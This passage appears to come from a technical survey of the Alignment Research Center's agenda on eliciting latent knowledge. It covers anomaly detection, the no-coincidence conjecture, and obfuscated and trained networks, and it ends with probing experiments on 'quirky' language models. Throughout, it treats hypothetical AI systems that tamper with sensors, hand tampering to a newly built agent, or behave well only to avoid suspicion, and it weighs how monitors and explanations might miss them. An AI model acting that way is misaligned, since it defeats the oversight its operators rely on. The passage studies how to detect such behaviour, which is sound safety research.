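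- Show that the AI knows what is going on. This requires a definition of knowledge, an algorithm that detects any tampering the system knows about, and a check that the system understands its situation well enough. Christiano suggests that real predictors may have a mechanical understanding of cameras and people that rules out cases like the Fermat test, since being prime is more like a bare fact with little internal structure.

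The second fallback has an awkward special case where the system builds another agent and leaves the tampering to it. This takes only one simple action, so even a random search has some chance of finding that action. But if the new agent has to aim at tampering, then some efficient procedure distinguishes tampering from ordinary work.

### How likely a discriminator is

In 2022 Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He considered this high enough to make the question a priority.

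The evidence in favour is that he knew of no counterexample, and that the plausible candidates fail in similar ways. For a 2 by 2 table of numbers, the determinant is $ad-bc$. It can be zero because the table has too many zeros, as when the whole bottom row is zero, or because the terms cancel, as with 1 and 2 above 2 and 4, which gives $4-4$. Replacing the non-zero entries with random numbers distinguishes the two cases, because the first determinant stays at zero and the second almost certainly doesn't. This also works for much larger tables.

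But the claim covers every circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory, physics and neural networks, and Christiano thinks any claim that broad is probably false. Nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" exactly, which makes it hard for outsiders to look for counterexamples. The determinant and the Fermat test also weaken the intuition that structure must be visible in a program to affect its output, because the output of each depends on structure that the computation never makes explicit.

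Finding the discriminator is also a problem. People had the Fermat test long before anyone had a robust primality test. An automatic method for upgrading the Fermat test would have to discover, without using any facts about numbers, something mathematicians learned only in the 1970s. Christiano wants a short description of the upgrade, such as an instruction to randomize certain parts of the Fermat test. If the description had fewer parameters than the test itself, a search that could find the test could plausibly find the upgrade too.

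He thinks this may be possible for a test known as randomized AKS, which replaces the number $a$ with an expression $a+X$ and checks whether

$$(a+X)^n\equiv a+X^n \pmod n.$$

Every prime passes the test. For $n=561$ and $a=1$, the $X^3$ term on the left side has coefficient 29,269,240, which isn't a multiple of 561, so 561 fails. Expanding the expression would take too long for large $n$, so the practical test treats $X^r$ as 1 for some small $r$. The change from $a$ to $a+X$ looks small, but nobody has shown how a machine could arrive at it without understanding why it works.

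### Asking whether every coincidence has a reason

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns a related belief into a mathematical statement. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that any apparently outrageous mathematical coincidence has a reason behind it. For example, if 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if they had no proof.

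Chebyshev's bias is a real example. Below 100, thirteen primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and eleven leave a remainder of 1. The first group's lead persists much further than chance would suggest. Mathematicians have a good informal explanation, but their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Suppose $C$ is such a circuit, taking $3n$ bits and returning $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if every input whose last $n$ bits are all zeros gives an output whose last $n$ bits are not all zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

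- whenever $C$ has property $P$, some $\pi$ whose length is polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept;
- when $C$ is drawn at random, there is a 99% chance that $V$ rejects it whichever $\pi$ of that length it receives.

To see why $P$ is surprising, treat $C$ as a random shuffling of all the strings of $3n$ bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is roughly

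$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n=10$ one would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is around $10^{-445}$.

ARC suggests building a random circuit from $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, with each gate drawn from the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. With $n=20$ there are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ such circuits, and the estimated probability that a given one has the property is about $10^{-455{,}000}$. If the circuits behaved like random shufflings, we would therefore expect none of them to have it. Yet a circuit that flips every bit does, since an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that every other exception also has some structure that can be described in a short string.

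The estimate assumes that random circuits resemble random shufflings, which is unproved. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves the weaker result that a random reversible circuit on $n$ bits with $L$ gates, for $L$ up to about $2^n$, almost certainly has no equivalent with fewer than about $L/(n^3\log n)$ gates. So most random circuits can't be shortened drastically, but they could still have other kinds of structure.

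ARC tried simpler versions first. One concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could succeed by trying a few random inputs, and many deep random circuits output the same bit every time. A second version concerned circuits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer worked, but ordinary random circuits still didn't behave like random functions, a problem that reversible circuits avoid.

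### Why 99% is so different from 100%

Suppose the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks the property. Take any ordinary circuit $D$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit, and build a reversible circuit that acts on three blocks of $n$ bits:

$$C'(x,y,z)=\begin{cases}(x,y,z) & \text{if } D(x)=1,\\ (x,y,\bar z) & \text{if } D(x)=0,\end{cases}$$

where $\bar z$ is $z$ with every bit flipped. If $z$ is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when $D(x)=1$. So $C'$ has the property exactly when $D$ never outputs 1.

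An accepted advice string would then be a short, checkable certificate that $D$ never outputs 1. A single input with $D(x)=1$ is a short certificate for the opposite claim. NP is the class of problems with short certificates for "yes", and coNP is the class with short certificates for "no". A perfect verifier would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

The 99% version lets the verifier accept a circuit because it has suspicious structure, without determining whether it has the property. For example, some circuits leave the first $n$ bits unchanged and transform the other $2n$ with no apparent pattern. Only $2^n$ inputs then need checking, so each of these circuits has the property with probability about $(1-2^{-n})^{2^n}$, or 37%. The verifier must accept the 37% that have the property and may be unable to tell them from the rest. But it can accept every circuit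 that leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged, because such circuits are a tiny fraction of random ones.

*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a follow-up from March 2025, applies the 99% only to random circuits that lack the property. It also shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Hilton, also of ARC, accepts either wording, because the two are equivalent if the property is rare among random circuits. If the property weren't rare, a circuit having it wouldn't be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

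Obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture, because the advice only has to exist. If someone obfuscates a circuit that has the property, the advice could be the original circuit, its explanation and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier could then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same circuit. For example, a form of obfuscation that Canetti, Chamon and colleagues proposed in 2024 makes many small random changes to a reversible circuit while preserving its function, and a list of those changes would be natural advice. Finding the list without help could be infeasible, so the conjecture could be true without giving anyone a usable way to interpret a predictor.

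### Where the conjecture stands

The conjecture appears to remain open as of December 2026, and ARC does not appear to have changed its statement of it. There is little direct evidence. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reported that among small circuits generated by a method a commenter had suggested, all those with the property showed very obvious structure, but large circuits could be different.

The conjecture is also hard to refute by example, because a short proof that a particular circuit has the property would explain why it does. Neyman noted that somebody could instead refute it by proving that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

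*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a former ARC intern, argues that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle will fail or be unprovable, because of either cryptography or Gödel's incompleteness theorems. One example is a circuit that always outputs 0 because part of it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can fully explain this circuit without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. Gödel's result guarantees that, for any given system, some true statements of a similar kind have no proof in that system. The intern still came to think the idea was worthwhile, because people get far with logic despite incompleteness, and realistic problems are often easier than the worst ones.

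ARC's research now rests on a different statement, the matching sampling principle, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). One can estimate a program's average output by running it on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, which gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. According to this principle, every program has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the program, that lets an estimator do at least as well in about the same time by reasoning from the code. The estimator has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the program, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

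Suppose a program outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tested, out of $2^n$ possible inputs. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. An estimator that starts from an average of 0 and has no explanation for the 1s should estimate $100/2^n$, because it has no basis for extrapolating from those hundred inputs to the rest. ARC calls the kind of reasoning it wants "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of it. One version of the principle covers every program that stops within a million steps, and a solution to that version would also work for every neural network architecture. That version comes very close to requiring a solution for all efficient programs.

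ARC took a bolder position in 2026. According to an ARC reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, it had previously expected to accept some facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, as unexplained regularities. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept such regularities only in data from the outside world. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

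Even a good explanation of a predictor wouldn't immediately give a test for tampering. Winer writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put it aside while it tries to explain why models achieve low loss at all.

### Whether trained networks belong to this class

The main reason to consider all efficient programs is that neural networks can implement them. Let $r(z)=\max(0,z)$, which is the operation that many artificial neurons apply to a weighted sum of their inputs. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then

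$$\text{not } x = r(1-x), \qquad x \text{ and } y = r(x+y-1).$$

These two gates are enough to build any circuit, so any obfuscated program can be implemented as a neural network of roughly the same size. Choosing a neural architecture therefore doesn't rule out obfuscated predictors, and a method that uses only the finished weights has to allow for them in the worst case.

An obvious objection is that training isn't designed to scramble code. An obfuscator is, and its output is usually much larger than the original program. Gradient descent favors better predictions, which scrambling doesn't improve. The chance of reaching an obfuscated solution by accident is tiny, so it matters only under a rule that ignores probability, such as the breaker's. The objection seems right about accidental obfuscation. It suggests using the history of training as well as the finished weights, or narrowing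 the class until detection is provably possible.

The Fermat test, however, is a short program that nobody obfuscated. A search for a primality test might well find it before anything better, because it is simpler than the tests that replaced it. A trained predictor could combine two mechanisms in the same way, just because one simple calculation covers both. Excluding obfuscated code would remove the difficulty cryptographers know how to create, but it wouldn't settle Christiano's question about discriminators.

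## Models that gradient descent can reach

Gradient descent gains nothing by scrambling code, which suggests a narrower class: only the predictors that gradient descent can produce. How much narrower this is depends on what "can produce" means. It might mean any of the following:

- Some choice of architecture, data and starting weights leads gradient descent to the predictor.
- An ordinary run leads to it, with a standard architecture and random starting weights.
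- An ordinary run leads to it, and the people who want to interpret the predictor have a record of the whole run.

Keeping a record of the weights during training gives the method $E$ the whole sequence $\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ instead of only the finished weights $\theta_N$, but it doesn't change which predictors are possible.

### Choosing the starting weights

Anyone who can choose the starting weights freely can load an obfuscated predictor that already has a low loss, and training will barely change it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) rules this out by fixing the starting network before the function to be learned is drawn, and proves that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is still universal. If some algorithm can learn functions from a given distribution in polynomial time, from polynomially many labelled examples, with accuracy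 $\alpha$, then SGD can train a network of polynomial size to almost the same accuracy.

In the proof, gradient descent emulates the other algorithm. The starting network is laid out so that the weight updates from each example carry out that algorithm's next steps. This still works when the gradients have small errors. A single starting network can work for every problem that some algorithm can learn within a fixed polynomial limit on examples and time.

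If efficient obfuscators exist, an algorithm that learns a predictor and then obfuscates it is still an efficient learning algorithm, so gradient descent on a suitable starting network should be able to emulate it. The class therefore contains almost everything that can be learned efficiently from examples, including versions that nobody can read. A record of the training run would help, because it would include the predictor before it was obfuscated.

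What SGD can learn depends on how precisely the computer calculates gradients. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) considers SGD that averages gradients over batches of $b$ examples, with precision $\rho$. It proves that SGD can simulate any algorithm that learns from samples if $b\rho$ is small enough. The gradients are then precise enough to show the effect of a single example, which changes the average by about $1/b$. If $b\rho^2$ is large enough, SGD can learn only what an algorithm could learn from approximate averages over the data.

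### What ordinary training fails to learn

Parity functions are the standard example of something that averages conceal. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of the numbers in some hidden subset $S$:

$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i .$$

Finding the set $S$ of input bits whose parity determines the label is easy with algebra, because each labelled example gives a linear equation and a computer can solve the equations. But any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the error of a network that computes the wrong parity gives no information about the right one.

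Abbe and Sandon measure this with the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the class, which they call cross-predictability ($CP$). For subsets of size $k$ it is about $1/\binom{n}{k}$. With 100 inputs, that is 1 in 161,700 for $k=3$ and about 1 in $10^{29}$ for $k=50$. They proved that

$$\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\frac12+\frac{J}{\sigma}\Big(\frac1m+CP\Big)^{1/4},$$

where $m$ is the batch size, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise added to each update, and $J$ adds up the sizes of the updates that the network would make on random labels. With huge batches, a tiny $CP$ and reasonable values of $J$ and $\sigma$, the accuracy can't be much better than guessing. Full gradient descent can therefore learn a random parity efficiently only if $k$ stays constant as $n$ grows. With $m=1$ the bound says nothing, which is consistent with the universality of SGD.

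The distribution of starting weights can also determine whether gradient descent learns a function. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, studied the product of all $d$ inputs, so there was no hidden subset to find. When each hidden-layer weight in their two-layer network starts at $+1$ or $-1$ at random, gradient descent learns the function perfectly in polynomially many steps. When the weights start from a normal distribution, noisy gradient descent with their loss function does no better in polynomial time than guessing.

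The reason is visible in a single neuron. If its weights $w_i$ are all $+1$ or $-1$, then

$$\prod_i x_i=\Big(\prod_i w_i\Big)(-1)^{(d-w\cdot x)/2}.$$

With four inputs and weights of $+1$, for example, the neuron's total is 4, 0 or $-4$ when the answer is $+1$, and 2 or $-2$ when it is $-1$. The total therefore determines the answer, and training only has to combine many such neurons. Normally distributed weights don't produce this pattern. Learning still works after random changes to the $\pm1$ weights if the changes are at most of order $1/d$, but Abbe and colleagues expect large enough changes to prevent it.

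These theorems narrow the class of ordinary runs and show that even a different random starting distribution can change it. But they restrict only which functions training can learn, not how a model computes them. An obfuscated predictor has the same outputs as the original, so these theorems can't exclude one and keep the other.

### Building an explanation alongside the model

A record of training might help because each step changes the model only a little. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano supposes that somebody has a formal definition of an explanation and a quick way to score one. Finding an explanation is then a search, which could run beside the search for the model. He argues by analogy with progressively more realistic kinds of training:

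1. Random or exhaustive search. If the explanation has no more parameters than the model, finding it should take no longer. A model and an explanation of $b$ bits each have $2^b$ candidates.
2. Local search. The model improves through small random changes. Someone who can explain the model before a change needs only to update the explanation. If the update is no larger than the change, finding it should again take no longer.
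3. Gradient descent. This is harder to analyse, but Christiano thinks it is probably manageable if local search is.

The assumption about size fails for the Game of Life. Its rules can be written in perhaps 200 bits, but a regularity in how the grid behaves might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano proposes searching for patterns while the model runs. Gliders matter only because the model simulates enough random cells for them to appear often, so a search with the same amount of computation should find them too.

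Local search can fail if a tiny change in the weights requires a large change in the explanation. Similarly, in the earlier case of a predictor that gradually moves from cells to gliders, the reporter needs a whole new translation at once. An explainer that tracked the glider model as it formed might handle this change better, provided that it recorded the new structure before it affected any predictions. Gradient descent also requires the score to improve as the explanation gets better, but a partial explanation may score no better than none.

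Christiano had no clear counterexample to the claim that explaining is about as easy as training. In 2026 he called it a bet about how the difficulty of explaining grows compared with the difficulty of finding. *Returning to ARC* cites the history of mathematics in its favour, since people have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand.

### The matching sampling principle

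Until 2025, the Center had no clear standard for a good enough explanation. The matching sampling principle described earlier supplies one by comparing explanations with random tests. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a model with parameters $\theta$, where $c$ specifies a question about the model and $x$ is a random input. The principle, as ARC states it, is that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ of length $O(|\theta|)$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$,

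$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling. As before, $G$ may take about as long as sampling. It must also be mechanistic, so it can't simply extrapolate from the inputs it has tested.

Structure can make such an estimator far better than sampling. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would take about $10^{18}$ runs to produce one disaster. Someone who knows the conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

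In other cases the explanation only narrows down what the estimator has to check. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might use only the first ten, and output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. There may be no reason for the 49%. The explanation would be that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator would check as many of the 1,024 settings as it had time for.

The claim above is only that an explanation exists. A second version, "train and explain", adds that an algorithm can find one. Let $T$ be a training algorithm that turns a random seed $s$ into parameters $T(s)$. The claim is that some explaining algorithm $\mathcal{X}$ turns the same seed into an explanation $\mathcal{X}(s)$, taking at most a constant factor longer than $T$, and that the inequality above holds on average over seeds as well as questions.

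This is weaker than a guarantee for every $M$ in $\text{Reach}(T)$ because it averages over seeds. Still, at most 1% of runs can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. The order of the quantifiers also matters. If $T$ simply loads obfuscated weights, a suitable $\mathcal{X}$ may exist because it can contain the original program, but the principle doesn't provide a way to write that $\mathcal{X}$.

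The record can contain facts that would take a lot of computation to check from the weights. Suppose $T$ tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is extremely high. An explainer with access to the search can report this fact, and the estimator can use it without checking it. ARC therefore doesn't require explanations to come with proof.

### Networks with random weights

The best result so far concerns networks that nobody has trained. A multilayer perceptron repeatedly multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function $\phi$ to every entry:

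$$M_\theta(x)=W^{(L+1)}\phi\big(W^{(L)}\cdots\phi(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big).$$

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take one such network with random weights and estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs. They never run an input through it. Their method follows the distribution of values from layer to layer:

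1. Summarise the inputs by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.
2. Update the cumulants for each matrix multiplication, which has an exact formula.
3. Update them for each $\phi$ by approximating it with a polynomial.
4. At the end, read off the estimated mean.

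Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$ gives a squared error of order $1/n^K$. An efficient version reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof assumes a fixed depth, polynomial functions $\phi$ and a target error that isn't too large.

In experiments with ordinary ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once $K$ reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like $(L/n)^K$. If so, doubling the depth at $K=4$ would multiply the error by 16, and a wider network should restore the advantage.

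The method does especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many random tests would usually have found no instance of the event. But when Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a small network to copy a random one, ordinary gradient descent was slightly more efficient. They suggest that their guarantees stop applying once training has changed the weights.

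### From random weights to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now has a competition to improve these estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The first task uses networks with eight hidden layers of width 256. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* presents the competition as preparation for adapting the analysis at each step of training.

Winer describes the full plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC would monitor training, detect structure as it enters the weights, and turn it into advice for an estimator. The estimator would predict how often the model causes a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that prediction.

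ARC's answer to obfuscation is to monitor the model during training. Winer accepts that analysing obfuscated weights after training would be hopeless in the worst case, but he thinks an observer could probably extract everything the model learns as it learns it. If the model discovers that a chemical improves refrigerators but ruins the ozone layer, that fact goes into the advice, and the estimator can use it to predict the damage.

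The advice also has to turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. The methods for random networks fail on trained weights because such weights are very unusual draws from a normal distribution, but they might be typical draws from another distribution. For example, a string of 1,000 bits in which every bit appears twice in a row is very rare among random strings, but it is typical if you choose 500 random bits and write each one twice. Once the advice describes the repetition, the estimator can treat the rest as random.

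ARC has sketched one way to do this with compression. Suppose an estimator works without advice on every program that a much shorter program can't quickly generate. For any other program, the advice would be the shorter program, and the estimator would analyse that instead. This requires solving the incompressible case first and finding the compression during training. ARC says it is unclear whether an explainer would have enough time to find it.

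AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human data, shows why the speed of the short program matters. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine the network, but recovering it from that description means training it again. Winer tentatively suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

This is the least developed part of the plan. Winer writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag. The most advanced attempt that ARC described in 2025 used a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. Low-order cumulants aren't enough there, because training can make the higher-order ones large. ARC proposed to supply the coefficients of a polynomial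 approximation as advice, and believed that an explainer could learn them alongside SGD. ARC still needed an efficient way to sum the infinite series that turns those coefficients into an estimate.

### What an explanation may take for granted

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little more than a year, set out his doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). His biggest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and analyzing the weights won't explain it any further. An explanation has to accept such facts as given, but if it can also accept as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it will miss a model that behaves well only to avoid suspicion.

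Trying to explain everything has the opposite problem. A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity accounts for both. An explainer rewarded for connecting them could devote all its effort to physics the model never learned. Matolcsi saw no way to direct that effort towards the facts that matter for safety.

He also worries about explanations that appeal to goals. People reasonably expect food in a shop because competent employees want to stock the shelves. The explanation "The camera shows a diamond because a competent AI wants it to" has the same form, but it would still be true if the AI had tampered with the camera.

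ARC's 2026 reply addresses some of this, because ARC now allows brute facts only about the data and wants them to be as simple as possible. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner biased toward simple facts wouldn't adopt it. ARC also no longer plans to divide a budget among things to explain. The explanation should cover the structure that training put into the model, while the estimator handles unstructured details by running for longer.

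The reply makes the plan clearer but more ambitious, and it doesn't answer the practical objection that developers may continue training an old model whose original run nobody watched. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC accepted that this could be fatal to the plan unless the developer trained a new model from scratch. He put the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0%, and reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

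### Does training prefer simple functions?

Without a usable record, one could still hope that ordinary training favours simple functions and that simple functions have readable internals. The parity theorems support the first hope in one sense, because gradient descent learns products of a few inputs much more easily than products of many. But the functions that are easier to learn don't always have shorter descriptions. "Multiply all 100 inputs" is shorter than a list of three particular inputs to multiply, yet ordinary networks can learn the three-input product efficiently, while gradient descent from normally distributed initial weights fails to learn the product of all inputs.

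Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers another measure, which is how much room there is around a solution in the space of weights. The share of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means more room. For two weights $a$ and $b$ between $-1$ and 1, compare the losses $a^2+b^2$ and $(ab)^2$. The first is below 0.0001 for about 0.008% of settings. The second is below 0.0001 for about 5.6% of them, because either weight can take almost any value when the other is near zero.

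In Bayesian learning from $n$ examples, a solution with average loss $\mathcal{L}$ gets a score of about

$$n\mathcal{L}+\lambda\log n,$$

and lower scores are better. A roomier solution can therefore beat a slightly more accurate one until there is enough data. SGD isn't exact Bayesian learning, so it takes further evidence to apply this to a real training run.

Such a preference would make accidental obfuscation less likely if scrambled code needs many weights to have precise values. It wouldn't make the remaining solutions readable. A weight that doesn't need a precise value may still not represent anything a person recognises, and the Fermat test is short but doesn't distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers.

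Favouring simplicity may also be the wrong approach for an explainer. One defence of ARC's plan is that SGD somehow determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives, so a similar process could make the same choices for explanations. Matolcsi replied that SGD might succeed because it favours simplicity. An explainer has a harder task, because it must reliably uncover scheming even when doing so neither improves the model's performance nor simplifies the explanation.

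### A simple task with unreadable weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested readability on the small networks in its *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The networks for this task read one number $x_t$ at a time and update a list of hidden values $h_t$:

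$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\big).$$

After the last number, another matrix turns the hidden values into a score for each position.

| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Best handmade version | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% | Fully |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | No |

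A model counts as "understood" here only if an explanation predicts its accuracy from its weights and relies on no more unexplained coincidences than training had to select for. ARC counts these coincidences in bits. For the 10-parameter model, it checked some signs and sizes (14 bits), four comparisons (4 bits), and two pairs of coefficients that had to match to about one part in 2,048 (22 bits). From these 40 bits, it derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

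That analysis examines every region of inputs on which the network behaves linearly. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the method doesn't work for the 432-parameter model. ARC looked for recognisable features instead. One neuron holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. ARC could describe five of the 16 neurons in this way, but most of the other 11 have dense connections and no clear role.

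The features did suggest a good design, in which a network computes the maximum of the list with each number left out in turn, then uses the results to find the second largest. ARC's handmade version needs 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16, so it can't be using the same layout. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones, so knowing a tidy way to perform the task didn't explain how this network performs it.

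This is evidence about full understanding, and a reporter might need less. For example, someone could read the largest number so far from the first two neurons, at least approximately. But even though ARC chose the task, knows exactly what the right answer is and can inspect every weight, it would still consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this model's accuracy as well as random sampling does. Christiano thinks that if the wider approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

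## Models trained to predict human data

ARC's small networks learned from lists of numbers, so their training did not particularly favour concepts that people would recognise. Most large models learn from text, images and labels that people produced. One practical reason to restrict the class to such models is that developers know what data they used, whereas they usually can't tell whether a network's internal variables are readable. But it is difficult to infer facts about a network from facts about its training data.

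### Why human data might help

When someone writes "the diamond is gone", the state of the vault affects the sentence only through what the writer believes. Write $w$ for the state of the world, $c$ for the writer's beliefs, expressed in the writer's own concepts, and $t$ for the text. Then

$$P(t\mid w,c)=P(t\mid c).$$

Once a predictor has $c$, more detail about the world doesn't improve its forecast of the text. Knowing the position of every atom in the vault is no more useful for predicting the next word than knowing that the writer thinks the diamond has gone. The same concepts also help predict millions of other sentences, so a network can reuse them, and any bias towards simple functions would favour that reuse.

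The argument is weaker for images. People choose what to photograph and how to label it, but light and lenses determine the pixels. It is weaker still for the SmartVault, whose camera records whatever happens in front of it. We would have no special reason to expect a predictor trained only on that footage to use human concepts. The vault's predictor would belong to this class only if its developers started with a model trained to predict human data and then trained it further on footage, which could change its concepts.

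### The simulator comes with the data

The variable $c$ records what the writer believes, which may be false. If a thief has fooled the writer, a good model should predict that the writer will say the diamond is safe. EleutherAI, an AI research group, makes the general point on its page about ELK: human writing contains many falsehoods, and a model that predicts it well will sometimes have to predict a falsehood.

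This makes the human simulator much shorter, because it can reuse the language model's own model of people. It only has to give the language model a description of the footage and output the model's prediction of what a person would write next.

Human data may shorten the direct translator too, because the predictor may already have a variable for whether the diamond is there. This depends on the variable being separate from what people would say, which there is some reason to expect. If ten witnesses describe the same burglary and disagree, a predictor can model all ten accounts with one set of events and ten viewpoints. But if the thief fools every witness in the same way and nobody ever finds out, the theft makes no difference to any of the texts, so representing it would not improve the predictor's output. Undetected tampering is also the case that the vault's owner most needs the reporter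 to catch.

Christiano and colleagues worry that as language models improve, it may become harder to tell whether a model's words express its own beliefs or just predict what a human would say.

### Reading true answers from models that give false ones

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which a model's output can differ from the truth. They fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of each of eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For addition, the mistake was to accept a result whose first digit is one too high, such as $37+15=62$.

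They then trained linear probes, which are very simple reporters. A probe takes the activations $h$, the numbers that one layer of the network produces, and computes a score

$$s(h)=v\cdot h+b,$$

where a high score means "true". The training examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions, all with Alice in the prompt. On these, "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" are the same, so the labels can't determine which of them the probe learns to track. The test used the hardest quarter of the questions with Bob in the prompt, where the two differ.

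Mallen and colleagues measured success by the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and one fitted to correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe that learned only from Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, so it recovered

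$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx0.76$$

of the gap, or 75% with unrounded figures.

Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe performed almost as well on the training distribution as the best layer's probe. This rule needs no labels for hard questions. They also tried an unsupervised method that searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the data, including Bob's.

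So some models in this class do hold the right answer in a form that a simple reporter can read, even while they output a wrong one. But Mallen and colleagues had trained these models on the right answers in Alice's contexts, and they added Bob's mistakes only after the models had already learned a great deal. The training didn't reward the models for making the truth hard to find, and people can check even the hardest sums in the test. The result is encouraging for small models whose knowledge people share, but it doesn't show what happens when a much more capable model learns something people don't know.

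More recent work has found that probes can fail on questions only slightly harder than those they were trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, made statements harder by adding steps. In the later layers of their main model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on claims like "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated claims and pairs of claims. In layers 4 to 10, it almost always ranked false negated claims above true ones, which suggests that it had learned something about the wording.

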